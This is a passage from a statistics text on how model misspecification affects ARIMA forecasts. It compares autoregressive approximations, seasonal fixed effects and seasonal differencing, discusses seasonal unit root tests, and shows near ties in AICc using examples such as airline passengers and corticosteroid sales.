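González Sopeña and colleagues test this on the same ARMA(1,1), fitting autoregressions of order 1 to 8 to 100 observations. The best value of the first coefficient falls from 0.628 in the AR(1) to 0.506 in the AR(4) and then stays there, close to its value of 0.5 in the infinite autoregression. From order 4 upwards, the wrong form adds almost no error at one, two or three steps, but the error from estimation keeps rising. Under the rule of $1/n$ per coefficient, estimation adds about 8% to the one-step mean squared error of an AR(8). It adds about 2% for an AR(2), whose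 form adds another 0.3%, so the AR(2) is practically as good as the true model. Kendall's shortcut works here, provided the autoregression is short.

An autoregression approximates a moving-average process less well when the moving-average coefficient is large in absolute value. Davies fitted autoregressions to an MA(1) with a coefficient of −0.8. Written as an autoregression, this process has infinitely many weights, which shrink by only a fifth at each lag. The table gives the extra squared error in one-step-ahead forecasts, first with the best coefficients and then with coefficients estimated from 50 observations.

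| Order of the autoregression | Best coefficients | Estimated, $n=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 16.7% |

Beyond order 5, each added autoregressive term worsens the forecasts through estimation error more than it improves them by bringing the model closer to the true one. Even the best autoregression forecasts nearly 13% worse than the true model with known coefficients, while having to estimate the true model's one coefficient would make its forecasts only about 2% worse.

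The error from choosing the wrong form depends on the size of the moving-average coefficient, $\theta$. Fitting an AR(1) to an MA(1) series raises the one-step mean squared forecast error by a fraction $\theta^4/(1+\theta^2)$, which is 0.7% for a coefficient of 0.3, 10% for 0.6 and 36% for 0.9. Two or more steps ahead, the increase is always below 7%.

Davies and Newbold conclude that long autoregressions can forecast very badly at common sample sizes. The thesis behind their article shows that this applies mainly near the invertibility boundary, where a moving-average coefficient approaches 1 in absolute value. If the true model is an ARMA(1,1) with a moving-average coefficient of 0.75, an AR(4) loses at most 5% one step ahead, ignoring estimation error, whatever the autoregressive coefficient.

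Davies regards processes near the boundary as fairly rare, but an analyst can create one by differencing too often. Differencing pure noise once produces an MA(1) with a coefficient of exactly −1. For that series, Davies shows that the one-step squared error of an autoregression of order $p$ exceeds the optimum by a fraction $1/(p+1)$, which is 20% for an AR(4) and 9% for an AR(10). If the noise is differenced twice, the excess for an AR(10) rises to 38% with ideal coefficients and 67% with coefficients estimated from 50 observations.

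### Seasonal and traffic models

González Sopeña and colleagues also simulate daily data with a weekly cycle from an ARIMA(2,0,2)(2,0,2)$_7$ model, then fit six successively smaller models to the data. The first drops one seasonal autoregressive term, and the next two drop the seasonal moving-average terms one at a time. The fourth has no seasonal terms, and the last two also drop one non-seasonal term each.

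One-step-ahead forecast error grows as more terms are left out of the model. The scale of the article's chart runs to 1,500%, so the added error from a wrong model form can be many times the unavoidable error, far more than in the ARMA(1,1) example. The increase was smaller at seven and 14 steps ahead. The article gives the orders of the weekly process but not its coefficients, so the size of the effect is hard to apply to other series. Leaving out seasonal terms with small coefficients would add much less error.

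Their last example starts from three models that traffic engineers have published for vehicle counts. All three use one seasonal difference and one seasonal moving-average term, but they disagree about the non-seasonal orders. González Sopeña and colleagues treat the largest, an ARIMA(2,0,1)(0,1,1)$_{96}$ for counts every 15 minutes, as the truth. They simulate 1,000 series of 500 observations and forecast up to 90 minutes ahead with four models:

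| Fitted model | Difference from the true model | Effect on the forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0,1)(0,1,1)$_{96}$ | none | estimation only |
| (2,0,1)(1,1,1)$_{96}$ | surplus seasonal autoregressive term | about the same as the true model |
| (2,0,0)(0,1,1)$_{96}$ | no moving-average term | clearly larger |
| (1,0,1)(0,1,1)$_{96}$ | no second autoregressive term | largest cost of wrong form |

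The pattern held at all six forecast horizons. All three published models look reasonable, and an analyst could easily have picked any of them. If the largest model is right, choosing either of the others makes the forecasts much less accurate.

The experiment assumes that the largest model is the true one. If a smaller model were true, the largest would contain an unneeded term, which would probably do little harm. Traffic engineers therefore cannot use the simulation to choose a model, but it does show that omitting a needed term is riskier than including an unneeded one, at least with 500 observations and coefficients like these.

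The framework is also limited to cases where the true and fitted models have the same differencing. All the traffic models use one seasonal difference and the weekly models use none, so neither experiment measures how much omitting a seasonal difference or adding one too many harms forecasts.

### How large a change is harmless

For a pure autoregression the trade-off has a simple form. If the last coefficient is $\phi_p$, dropping it raises the one-step squared error by

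$$\frac{\phi_p^2}{1-\phi_p^2}$$

with the best remaining coefficients. That is 1% for a coefficient of 0.1, 10% for 0.3 and 33% for 0.5. Keeping the term costs about $1/n$, so the two costs balance when the coefficient is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. The threshold is 0.14 for 50 observations, 0.10 for 100 and 0.04 for 500. In a long series, a surplus term costs a fraction of a percent while a missing one can cost a third, which is the same asymmetry as in the traffic example. In a short series the difference is smaller, and leaving out a weak term may even improve the forecast.

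*Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with a more complicated model, a neural network with ARMA errors whose true orders are (1,2). Models with extra ARMA terms forecast about as accurately as the correct one at every sample size tested, and so did a model with orders (1,1), which lacks the second moving-average term.

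Adding terms to a low-order autoregression often does little to improve forecasts of economic data. Müller and Stock describe low-order autoregressions as good benchmarks for many economic series, with perhaps "some small amount of linear predictability" beyond them. This fits the M-Competition result that fixed low orders did at least as well as selected ones. However, Müller and Stock's own method did improve on the autoregressions when they tried it on 132 monthly US series.

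*On Using a Different Time Series Forecasting Model for Each Forecast Lead* (Findley, 1983) shows in theory and on data that a separate autoregression for each horizon can forecast better than a single one for all horizons. For a stationary series, the choice stops mattering at long enough horizons.

In a differenced series, the extra forecast error can instead grow with the horizon. When Davies approximated the Norwegian ARIMA(4,1,1) with an ARIMA(4,1,0), the extra squared error was 4% one year ahead but 22% six years ahead. Both models have one difference and no constant, so their forecasts level off, but at different values. The final effect of a shock on the level is $\theta(1)/\phi(1)$, the sum of the moving-average polynomial's coefficients divided by the sum of the autoregressive polynomial's. It is about 0.5 in the original model and 1.4 in the approximation. An unexpected rise of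 100 births would therefore lift the distant forecasts by roughly 50 in the original and 140 in the approximation, even though the two models' forecasts for the next year are close.

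## What seasonal terms do, and what happens without them

Forecasts from a low-order non-seasonal model soon settle on a level or a straight line, so if sales peak every summer, the model will usually miss the next peak.

Take a monthly series that follows a perfect sine wave around 100, with an amplitude of 10 and no noise. From the peak, a random walk forecasts 110 for every month of the next year, while the series falls to 90 and climbs back, and the RMSE over those twelve months is 12.2. Three months later the series passes through 100. The same model now forecasts 100 throughout, with an RMSE of 7.1. For a flat forecast from any month,

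$$\text{MSE over the next year} = 50 + (y_T-100)^2$$

where 50 is the variance of the wave and the second term is the penalty for starting away from the mean. Pooling all twelve starting months gives an RMSE of 10.

One month ahead, the ranking reverses. The error is only 1.3 near the peak, where the wave moves slowly, but 5.0 when the series is passing through its mean. The result of an evaluation from a single forecast origin therefore depends on the time of year as well as the model.

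An AR(1) fitted to this wave has a coefficient of 0.87. From the peak its forecasts drift back to 100, which lowers the RMSE to 8.6, and from the mean they stay at 100. One low-order model does much better. Every wave with a period of twelve months satisfies

$$y_t-100=\sqrt3\,(y_{t-1}-100)-(y_{t-2}-100)$$

so an AR(2) with coefficients 1.73 and −1 forecasts it without error. With noisy data the second estimate usually comes out closer to zero, and the projected wave then shrinks. At −0.9 it loses nearly half its amplitude in a year. Most seasonal patterns are also less smooth than a sine wave. A December peak in retail sales combines waves of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months, and an AR(2) can follow only one of them.

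Leaving out a weak seasonal pattern can be the right choice, despite the large losses in accuracy in the weekly simulation by González Sopeña and colleagues. Suppose there are five years of monthly data, and the rest of the series is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the rule of $1/n$ per coefficient, eleven extra monthly effects add 11/60, or 18%, to the mean squared error. Omitting a sine wave of amplitude $A$ adds $A^2/2$. The two increases are equal when $A$ is about $0.6\sigma$. A single sine and cosine pair needs only two coefficients, which lowers the threshold to about $0.26\sigma$.

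### Fixed, fading and evolving patterns

An analyst can build a seasonal pattern into the model as fixed effects, as a seasonal autoregressive term, or through seasonal differencing, usually with a seasonal moving-average term. In the simplest monthly versions:

| Specification | Equation | Pattern in the forecasts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | $y_t=\alpha_{\text{month}}+u_t$ | repeats unchanged for ever | more than one cycle |
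| Seasonal AR | $y_t-\mu=\Phi(y_{t-12}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t$ | fades by a factor $\Phi$ each year | at least two cycles |
| Seasonal difference and MA | $y_t=y_{t-12}+\varepsilon_t+\Theta\varepsilon_{t-12}$ | repeats, but each new year revises it | at least two cycles, one of them lost to differencing |

In the first row, $\alpha_{\text{month}}$ is a separate mean for each calendar month and $u_t$ is the remainder, which usually needs an ARIMA model. In the textbook chapter *Seasonal Models*, for example, fitting monthly means and a straight trend to carbon dioxide levels at Alert, in northern Canada, leaves strongly autocorrelated residuals.

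To see how the forecasts differ, suppose a series has a mean of 100, its January value was 110 for nine years, and its tenth January value is 120.

| Model | Next January | The one after | The third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Seasonal AR, $\Phi=0.7$ | 114 | 109.8 | 106.9 |
| Seasonal difference, $\Theta=-0.6$ | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| Seasonal difference alone | 120 | 120 | 120 |

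The fixed-effects model averages all ten Januaries. With $\Theta=-0.6$, the third model carries forward 40% of the surprise, so its forecast is a weighted average of past Januaries with weights of 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on. The last row is the seasonal naive forecast. The two middle models give the same forecast for next January, but their forecasts for the January after that differ by 4.

If the seasonal pattern is fixed and the rest is noise, forecasts from the seasonally differenced model have a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2/(1-\Theta)$. This is twice the noise variance for the seasonal naive forecast ($\Theta=0$), 1.25 times for $\Theta=-0.6$ and 1.05 times for $\Theta=-0.9$. Fixed effects estimated from $n$ years have an error of $(1+1/n)\sigma^2$, so the model with $\Theta=-0.6$ is only as accurate as a four-year average. If January instead moves permanently to a new level, the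 forecast with $\Theta=-0.6$ moves 40%, 64% and 78% of the way there after one, two and three years. With fixed effects and ten years of earlier history, it moves 9%, 17% and 23% of the way.

The two specifications are closer relatives than they look. Bell (1984), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Models with Monthly Means and Models*, with seasonal differencing, proved that they coincide when $\Theta=-1$ (+1 in Bell's notation, which puts a minus sign in front of the coefficient). Take the seasonal difference of the fixed-effects model. Each month's mean cancels against itself, leaving

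$$(1-B^{12})y_t=(1-B^{12})u_t$$

which is a seasonally differenced model with a coefficient of −1. Going the other way requires an assumption about the first twelve observations, because the differenced equation does not cover them. Bell argues that analysts can ignore this in practice, since the data can hardly check the assumption and its influence vanishes as the series gets longer. An estimate of $\Theta$ near −1 is therefore a sign that the pattern is fixed. Franses (1993), in *A model selection procedure for time series with seasonality*, turns the idea into a formal test based on the autocorrelations of the moving-average part.

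All three specifications can be fitted to very short series. A model with one ordinary and one seasonal difference and two moving-average coefficients loses 13 months to differencing, so 16 months are enough to estimate the coefficients and the variance. *Know your time series* gives a minimum of 17 months, or nine quarters, for seasonal exponential smoothing. These minimums are a poor guide to forecast quality. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, stress that the amount of extra data needed depends on the noise and that no simple rule gives it. For a fixed monthly effect, the standard error after $n$ years is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For $\Phi=0.7$ or $\Theta=-0.6$, estimates from five years of monthly data have a margin of error of roughly ±0.2.

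### The airline passengers

The best-known seasonal ARIMA model comes from Box and Jenkins, who fitted an ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ to the logarithm of monthly airline passenger numbers. Forecasters still call it the airline model. It applies both a first and a seasonal difference, and the seasonal difference already contains a first difference:

$$1-B^{12}=(1-B)(1+B+B^2+\dots+B^{11})$$

For monthly data, the seasonal difference 1 − B¹² factors into (1 − B)(1 + B + … + B¹¹), where B shifts the series back one month. The second bracket adds up twelve consecutive months, which removes any fixed seasonal pattern. It has eleven roots on the unit circle, two for each of the cycles of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and one for the two-month cycle. The first bracket adds a root at frequency zero, which belongs to the trend. Taking an extra first difference assumes 13 unit roots in total, two of them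 at frequency zero. Without a constant, the forecasts then follow a straight line whose slope depends on recent growth, plus the latest seasonal pattern.

In Box and Jenkins's example, all 36 monthly forecasts from a single origin were too high. Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, suspected that over-differencing was the cause. If the seasonal pattern is fixed, one first difference and twelve monthly effects are enough, and the other twelve unit roots are unnecessary.

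For each of two seasonal patterns, Franses first simulated 100 series of 120 months from a process of this simpler kind and fitted the doubly differenced model to them. A test for autocorrelated residuals over 12 lags, at the 10% level, rejected the wrong model for only 31 of the 100 series with one pattern and 36 of the 100 with the other. When the test did not reject the model, the 36 forecasts for a series were often nearly all too high or nearly all too low.

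Franses then analysed three real series in logarithms: the airline data, Dutch industrial production from 1969 to 1987, and Dutch car registrations from 1978 to 1988. He held back the last 36 months of each and tested the rest for unit roots one frequency at a time. No test rejected the root at frequency zero, so a first difference was reasonable. In all three series, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all ten roots for cycles of 2.4 to 12 months were present, with statistics of 15.3, 25.0 and 16.1 against a 5% critical value of about 4.5. The evidence for fixed seasonality was weakest for the car registrations, where tests of individual frequencies gave mixed results.

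The forecasts for the 36 held-back months had these errors, where 0.08 in logarithms is about 8%:

| Series | Model | MAE | RMSE | Outcomes above the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | two differences | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0 of 36 |
| | monthly effects | 0.067 | 0.079 | 4 of 36 |
| Industrial production | two differences | 0.044 | 0.051 | 33 of 36 |
| | monthly effects | 0.033 | 0.044 | 24 of 36 |
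| Car registrations | two differences | 0.221 | 0.280 | 5 of 36 |
| | monthly effects | 0.124 | 0.148 | 22 of 36 |

Monthly effects nearly halved the error for car registrations and clearly improved the forecasts for industrial production. They barely helped with the airline series, which prompted these tests, and 32 of the 36 forecasts were still too high, probably because growth slowed in the first forecast year. Passenger numbers grew by 12% in 1957, the last year before the forecasts, but by only 3% in 1958, then by 12% and 11% in the next two years. Any model that projected the earlier growth would have overestimated growth by about nine percentage points in the first year and stayed too high afterwards.

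One-sided errors are also weaker evidence of a wrong model than they seem, because forecasts from one origin share the same early shocks and their errors are therefore correlated. Franses expects between 12 and 24 of the 36 outcomes to lie above the forecast, which would be right if the errors were independent. When a random walk is forecast with the correct model, all 36 errors have the same sign 19% of the time, and the number of outcomes above the forecast falls between 12 and 24 less than a quarter of the time. The problem is milder but still present in Franses's simulated series, where shocks partly fade.

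The error figures are better evidence, though they come from only one forecast origin per series. The comparison also slightly favours monthly effects, because Franses searched for suitable ARMA terms for those models but gave every doubly differenced model the same three moving-average terms. The lag-12 estimates in the doubly differenced models were between −0.57 and −0.73, well short of −1, so an analyst following Bell's reasoning would have seen no clear sign of fixed seasonality, even though the unit-root tests strongly suggested it.

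### Tests for seasonal unit roots

Like ADF and KPSS, the seasonal tests differ mainly in their null hypothesis, which decides what happens when the data are inconclusive.

| Test | Null hypothesis | If the test does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| HEGY (Hylleberg, Engle, Granger and Yoo) | a unit root at the frequency tested | treat that wave as evolving |
| OCSB (Osborn, Chui, Smith and Birchenhall) | the series needs a full seasonal difference | difference seasonally |
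| Canova-Hansen | the seasonal pattern is stable | use fixed effects |

Franses used a monthly version of HEGY. *Mean shifts, unit roots and forecasting seasonal time series* (Paap, Franses and Hoek, 1997) sets out the original quarterly version, which regresses the yearly change $y_t-y_{t-4}$ on combinations of past values, seasonal effects and lagged changes. The sum of four consecutive quarters keeps the trend and removes the seasonal waves. A sum with alternating signs isolates the wave that repeats every two quarters, and the difference between values two quarters apart isolates the one that repeats every year. As in the ADF test, a coefficient of zero means a unit root, in this case in the trend or wave that the combination isolates. The yearly wave has two coefficients, and both must be zero for it to have a unit root.

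OCSB tests the seasonal difference as a whole. It regresses the doubly differenced series on the lagged seasonal difference and the first difference from a year earlier, and keeps the seasonal difference unless the coefficient on the year-earlier first difference is significant. The Canova-Hansen test is a seasonal counterpart of KPSS, applied to deviations from fixed seasonal effects.

None of these tests is conclusive with monthly data. *Performance of seasonal unit root tests for monthly data*, a simulation study, urges particular caution with monthly HEGY. It finds that OCSB keeps closer to its stated error rate and is better at detecting fixed seasonality, but warns that OCSB may impose invalid restrictions, because a series can have unit roots at some seasonal frequencies and not at others. Swanson and Urbach (2013), in *Prediction and Simulation Using Simple Models Characterized by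 Nonstationarity and Seasonality*, also found that HEGY's false rejection rates were far from the stated ones. They simulated seasonally differenced series with moving-average coefficients of −0.6 to −0.9, which partly cancel the seasonal differencing and make an evolving pattern look fixed.

A one-time change in the pattern biases HEGY in the other direction. If a statistical agency changes its methods and January's figures are higher from then on, the test tends to find unit roots that are not there. Paap and colleagues recommend allowing for such a shift in the test regression.

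### Which specification forecasts better

*Seasonal unit roots and forecasts of two-digit European industrial production* (Osborn, Heravi and Birchenhall, 1999) found that the model favoured by seasonal unit root tests can differ from the one that forecasts best. The study used monthly output in major industries in Germany, France and the UK, where seasonal effects typically explained at least 80% of the variation in monthly growth. For most series the tests favoured first differences with monthly effects, but models in annual differences often gave the best forecasts up to a year ahead. The models with monthly effects did best at short horizons, on the series with the strongest seasonality.

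*Do seasonal unit roots matter for forecasting monthly industrial production?* (2004) supports the opposite choice. It starts with a model of industrial production in 16 OECD countries that has all eleven seasonal unit roots, then uses AIC and BIC to check whether some of the seasonal cycles are really stationary. When the criteria favoured fewer unit roots, the reduced model generally forecast better one month ahead. The two studies do not quite contradict each other, since this one covers only one-month-ahead forecasts and allows some seasonal cycles to have unit roots while others are stationary.

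A seasonally differenced model has seasonal unit roots, and without other terms it treats the twelve calendar months as separate random walks. Over long horizons, January and July can therefore drift away from their usual relation and, as Swanson and Urbach put it, winter can become summer. They forecast 14 US monthly series, including industrial production, retail sales and consumer prices, at horizons of 1, 3, 12 and 60 months. The model with seasonal unit roots significantly beat a random walk on eight series one month ahead. At the longer horizons, it had the lowest squared error for only one series, at one horizon.

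The random walk in that comparison has no seasonality, so the one-month result shows that seasonal terms helped, but not that the seasonal pattern evolved. Swanson and Urbach blame estimation error for the poor results at longer horizons, and their simulations support this. When they generated series with seasonal unit roots and a moving-average coefficient of −0.9, the random walk still forecast better than the correctly specified model about half the time at 12 months and three-quarters of the time at 60. On the real data, the best model for eight of the series was a periodic autoregression, which has separate coefficients for each calendar month. Fixed monthly effects did reasonably well at every horizon.

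When the seasonal pattern changes, seasonal differencing can forecast better or worse than the alternatives. *An empirical study of seasonal unit roots in forecasting* (Clements and Hendry, 1997) shows that imposing unit roots can make a sequence of forecasts more robust when the fixed effects shift. A seasonally differenced model picks up the new pattern within a year or two, as in the January example, while a model with fixed effects keeps averaging in the old one. Paap and colleagues, in the same journal issue, instead estimate the date and size of the shift. They applied this method to quarterly consumption in Sweden, the UK and the US, where HEGY tests had found unit roots at every frequency. One quarter ahead, the seasonally differenced model had a mean squared error 17% higher than the shift model for the UK and 24% higher for the US, but 39% lower for Sweden.

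In Paap and colleagues' simulations of 136 quarters, the shift model beat the HEGY-selected one in 80% to 95% of cases when the series contained a shift. When the series had seasonal unit roots, the HEGY-selected model won about 70% of the time one and four quarters ahead. Eight quarters ahead, the wrong model often won, which they call surprising but do not explain. Their advice also depends on when the shift happens. An analyst can model a break well inside the sample, but not one that comes after the forecast origin. In that case, the adaptability that Clements and Hendry describe is more useful.

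A seasonal difference can also be wrong because only some of the waves evolve. In Nikolakakou (2022), in *A simulation study on forecasting seasonal time series under mis-specification*, a master's thesis, the true process has unit roots only for the twelve-month wave:

$$(1-\sqrt3B+B^2)\,y_t=\varepsilon_t$$

This is the AR(2) from the sine-wave example, with shocks added. Over 1,000 simulated series, an ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ had larger errors than the true model at most horizons but matched it twelve months ahead. The algebra explains why. The seasonal difference ignores everything that has happened since the same month last year, so its error variance is $24\sigma^2$ at every horizon up to twelve. The true model's error variance rises with the horizon:

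| Months ahead | True model | Seasonal difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\sigma^2$ | $24\sigma^2$ | 24 |
| 3 | $8\sigma^2$ | $24\sigma^2$ | 3 |
| 6 | $12\sigma^2$ | $24\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| 12 | $24\sigma^2$ | $24\sigma^2$ | 1 |

At twelve months, both models forecast the last observed value because the projected wave has completed a full cycle, so comparing them only at that horizon would show no difference. The experiment overstates how much accuracy a careful analyst would lose, because they would see strong autocorrelation in the residuals and add non-seasonal terms to the differenced model.

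### The wrong period, and more than one cycle

All of this assumes that the analyst has set the right period $m$. Differencing at lag $k$ multiplies a wave of period $m$ by

$$2\left|\sin\frac{\pi k}{m}\right|$$

This is zero if $k$ is a multiple of $m$. If someone treats monthly data as quarterly and sets the period to 4, the seasonal difference subtracts September's value from January's and makes the yearly wave 1.73 times as large. On the sine wave, repeating the last four months gives an average RMSE of 12.2 over the next four, compared with 7.1 for forecasting the mean. A period of 6 doubles the wave. A period of 24 removes the wave, but it uses values from two years earlier and loses one more year of data than a period of 12. In R, a series created with the basic `ts` function has a period of 1 unless the analyst sets one, and the software then tries no seasonal terms.

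Some seasonal periods are not whole numbers. A year has about 52.18 weeks, so a pattern with a period of exactly 52 weeks drifts from the calendar by a week every five or six years. This barely affects a seasonal difference, which compares each week with the one a year earlier, but fixed effects for each week number gradually blur a sharp holiday peak.

Daily data usually have both a weekly and a yearly cycle, but a seasonal ARIMA model can include only one seasonal period. If the longer cycle is a whole multiple of the shorter one, the longer period can cover both. The course notes *Harmonic predictors and multiple seasonality* describe half-hourly British electricity demand, with 48 observations a day and 336 a week, and estimate that a seasonal ARIMA with $m=336$ would need at least 1,000 observations and run slowly. A year is not a whole number of weeks, so a seasonal difference at lag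 365 compares each Saturday with a Friday, while a lag of 364 keeps the weekdays aligned but shifts by a day or two against the calendar each year.

Long periods cause trouble even on their own. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* explains that seasonal ARIMA is designed for short periods such as 4 or 12, and recommends sine and cosine waves, called Fourier terms, for longer ones. For daily data an analyst can combine them with weekly ARIMA terms:

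$$y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k\sin\frac{2\pi kt}{365.25}+b_k\cos\frac{2\pi kt}{365.25}\right]+\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ follows an ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_7$ model. With $K=3$ the yearly pattern takes six coefficients, while separate effects for each day of the year would take 364. A small $K$ gives a smooth pattern and a larger one allows sharper peaks, so $K$ is one more number that the analyst has to choose and record. OTexts' *Complex seasonality* uses Fourier terms for both cycles in a series with periods of 169 and 845 observations.

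Fourier terms with constant coefficients are another form of fixed effects, so they carry the same risk if the pattern changes. In the model above, the weekly pattern can evolve but the yearly one cannot. When the seasonality evolves, *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data* recommends TBATS, an exponential smoothing model whose seasonal waves can change. It recommends the ARIMA approach when other variables help to predict the series.

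How much the yearly cycle matters depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose the cycle is a sine wave with an amplitude of 10, and the model has only a weekly seasonal difference, so its forecasts repeat the last observed week. The yearly cycle then adds an error of at most 1.2 one week ahead, but up to 20 half a year ahead. A short history makes this worse, because half a yearly cycle looks like a trend. If the data run from a trough of 90 in January to a peak of 110 in July, a model with drift extends the rise and forecasts 130 for the following January, when the series will be back at 90.

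## Why models that fit almost equally well can forecast differently

An analyst who plans a year's stock needs forecasts for all twelve months, but software fits an ARIMA model to errors one month ahead. The likelihood multiplies together the probability of each observation given the ones before it. With normally distributed shocks and a reasonably long series, this comes to

$$-2\log L\approx T\log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)+T$$

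where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the mean squared one-step residual. AICc adds only the penalty for parameters.

### What one-step fit leaves out

Suppose an analyst fits an AR(1) to a long stationary series that may not be an AR(1) at all. The estimated coefficient approaches $\rho_1$, the autocorrelation at lag 1, and the forecast $h$ steps ahead multiplies the last deviation from the mean by $\rho_1^h$. Findley, in *Asymptotic Stationarity Properties of Out-of-Sample Forecast Errors of Misspecified RegARIMA Models*, shows that the mean squared error then approaches

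$$\gamma_0\left[(1-\rho_h^2)+(\rho_h-\rho_1^h)^2\right]$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the series and $\rho_h$ its true autocorrelation at lag $h$. The term $1-\rho_h^2$ is the error of the best linear forecast from the last observation alone. The squared gap is the cost of assuming that the autocorrelation at lag $h$ is $\rho_1^h$, and at one step it is always zero.

A monthly series might have an autocorrelation of 0.8 at lag 1 and, because of its seasonal pattern, 0.7 at lag 12. An AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.8 matches the first but implies an autocorrelation of only $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$ at lag 12. The mean squared error of its forecasts is 36% of the series' variance one month ahead and 91% twelve months ahead. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, has an error of 60% at both horizons, so it is clearly less accurate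 than the AR(1) one month ahead but clearly more accurate twelve months ahead.

Even with the right orders, a small error in a coefficient compounds over successive forecast steps. If the true model is an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.95, using 0.97 raises the one-step squared error by 0.4% and lowers the log-likelihood over 100 observations by only 0.2. For a series with a mean of 100 and a last value of 120, the two coefficients give forecasts of 119.0 and 119.4 one step ahead, but 105.8 and 109.6 at 24 steps.

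### An AR(2) that imitates a seasonal cycle

The problem is worse for seasonal data, because a non-seasonal model can follow a yearly cycle closely from month to month and still lose it over a year. The AR(2) that reproduced the sine wave belongs to a family with one free number, $r$:

$$y_t-\mu=1.732\,r\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)-r^2(y_{t-2}-\mu)$$

Its forecasts are a twelve-month wave that shrinks by a factor $r$ every month. For a wave around 100 with an amplitude of 10, the forecasts from a peak are:

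| Model | Next month | Peak in one year | Peak in two years | Amplitude left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2), $r=0.99$ | 108.66 | 108.9 | 107.9 | 79% |
| AR(2), $r=0.95$ | 108.64 | 105.4 | 102.9 | 29% |
| Seasonal difference | 108.66 | 110 | 110 | 100% |

Next month's forecasts agree to within 0.02, while those for the peak in two years differ by up to 7.

A short series may not be enough to determine $r$. If the data come from the AR(2) with $r=0.95$, using the coefficients for $r=0.99$ raises the expected one-step squared error by 3.3%. With five years of monthly data, this increase corresponds to an AICc gap of about 1.9. The opposite mistake is easier to detect, since using 0.95 when the true value is 0.99 raises the error by 15%.

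More noise lowers $r$ further. When independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 is added to the perfect wave, the best-fitting AR(2) has an $r$ of about 0.95. Its cycle shortens to 11.7 months, so after two years its forecasts peak more than half a month early. With a noise standard deviation of 2.2, $r$ falls to 0.66. That model still explains 69% of the variance one month ahead, but its forecasts a year ahead retain less than 1% of the wave's amplitude. An analyst who judged it by its one-step fit could easily conclude that it had captured the seasonality.

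### Near ties and Akaike weights

If $\Delta$ is the difference between a model's AICc and the lowest AICc among the candidates, $e^{-\Delta/2}$ measures how well the data support that model relative to the best one, after the penalty for extra parameters. When the two models have the same number of parameters, $\Delta=T\log(\hat\sigma_1^2/\hat\sigma_2^2)$, so $\Delta$ also gives the ratio of their estimated one-step error variances.

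| AICc gap | Relative support | Extra one-step squared error, $T=60$ | Same, $T=192$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 148 to 1 | 18% | 5.3% |

By a common rule of thumb, models with an AIC within 2 of the lowest have substantial support, and models more than 10 above it have practically none. In a long series, however, even a gap of 10 can reflect only a modest difference in one-step prediction error.

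Akaike weights rescale the support so that it adds up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

The two models for Egyptian exports, with AICc values of 294.3 and 294.7, get weights of 55% and 45%. Forecasters can use these weights to average the models' forecasts. People often read them as the probability that each model is the best, but they depend on which candidates are included. Adding a third model with an AICc of 294.3 would change the weights to 35%, 29% and 35%, even if it were almost a copy of the first.

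Models with nearly equal AIC sometimes give nearly the same forecasts. If one model is the other plus a useless term, its fit cannot be worse, so its AIC can be at most 2 higher. The estimate of the extra coefficient is then close to zero, and the forecasts barely differ. Near ties matter more between models of different form, such as one with a seasonal autoregressive term and one with a seasonal moving-average term. The only way to find out whether the forecasts differ is to compute both sets at the horizon of interest.

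### Why the scores cannot settle the differencing

AICc cannot compare models with different $d$ or $D$, the choices with the largest long-run effect, because differencing changes the data. Such a comparison would depend on the units of measurement. Restating a series in cents instead of dollars multiplies every value by 100 and adds $2\log 100=9.2$ to $-2\log L$ for each observation. These additions cancel between models with the same differencing. A model with an extra first difference has one fewer observation, so the change to cents lowers its AICc by 9.2 relative to the other model's. An extra monthly seasonal difference removes twelve observations, so the relative reduction is about 110. Changing the units could therefore change which $d$ appears better without changing any forecast except for its units.

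AIC values may also not be comparable between types of model or between software functions. *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, notes that an ARIMA(0,1,1) and simple exponential smoothing are equivalent but have different AIC values because the software treats their starting values differently. Some programs also leave a constant out of the formula. *AIC calculations* (Hyndman, 2023) explains why two R functions for linear regression, `lm` and `TSLM`, return different AICs. AIC values can be compared safely only if they come from the same function, on the same data, with the same differencing.

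### The corticosteroid example

*Seasonal ARIMA models*, from an earlier edition of the OTexts textbook, gives an example of models that fit almost equally well, using monthly corticosteroid sales (drug code H02) in Australia from July 1991 to June 2008. After taking logs and a seasonal difference, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos used autocorrelation plots to identify a possible ARIMA(3,0,0)(2,1,0)$_{12}$ model and compared it with six variations. They then refitted the models to the data up to June 2006 and forecast the last two years to measure accuracy. The weights below are calculated from the textbook's AICc values, which are rounded to whole numbers.

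| Model | AICc | Akaike weight | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0,1)(0,1,2)$_{12}$ | −485 | 45% | 0.0622 |
| (3,0,1)(1,1,1)$_{12}$ | −484 | 27% | 0.0630 |
| (3,0,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ | −484 | 27% | 0.0644 |
| (3,0,1)(2,1,0)$_{12}$ | −476 | 0.5% | 0.0646 |
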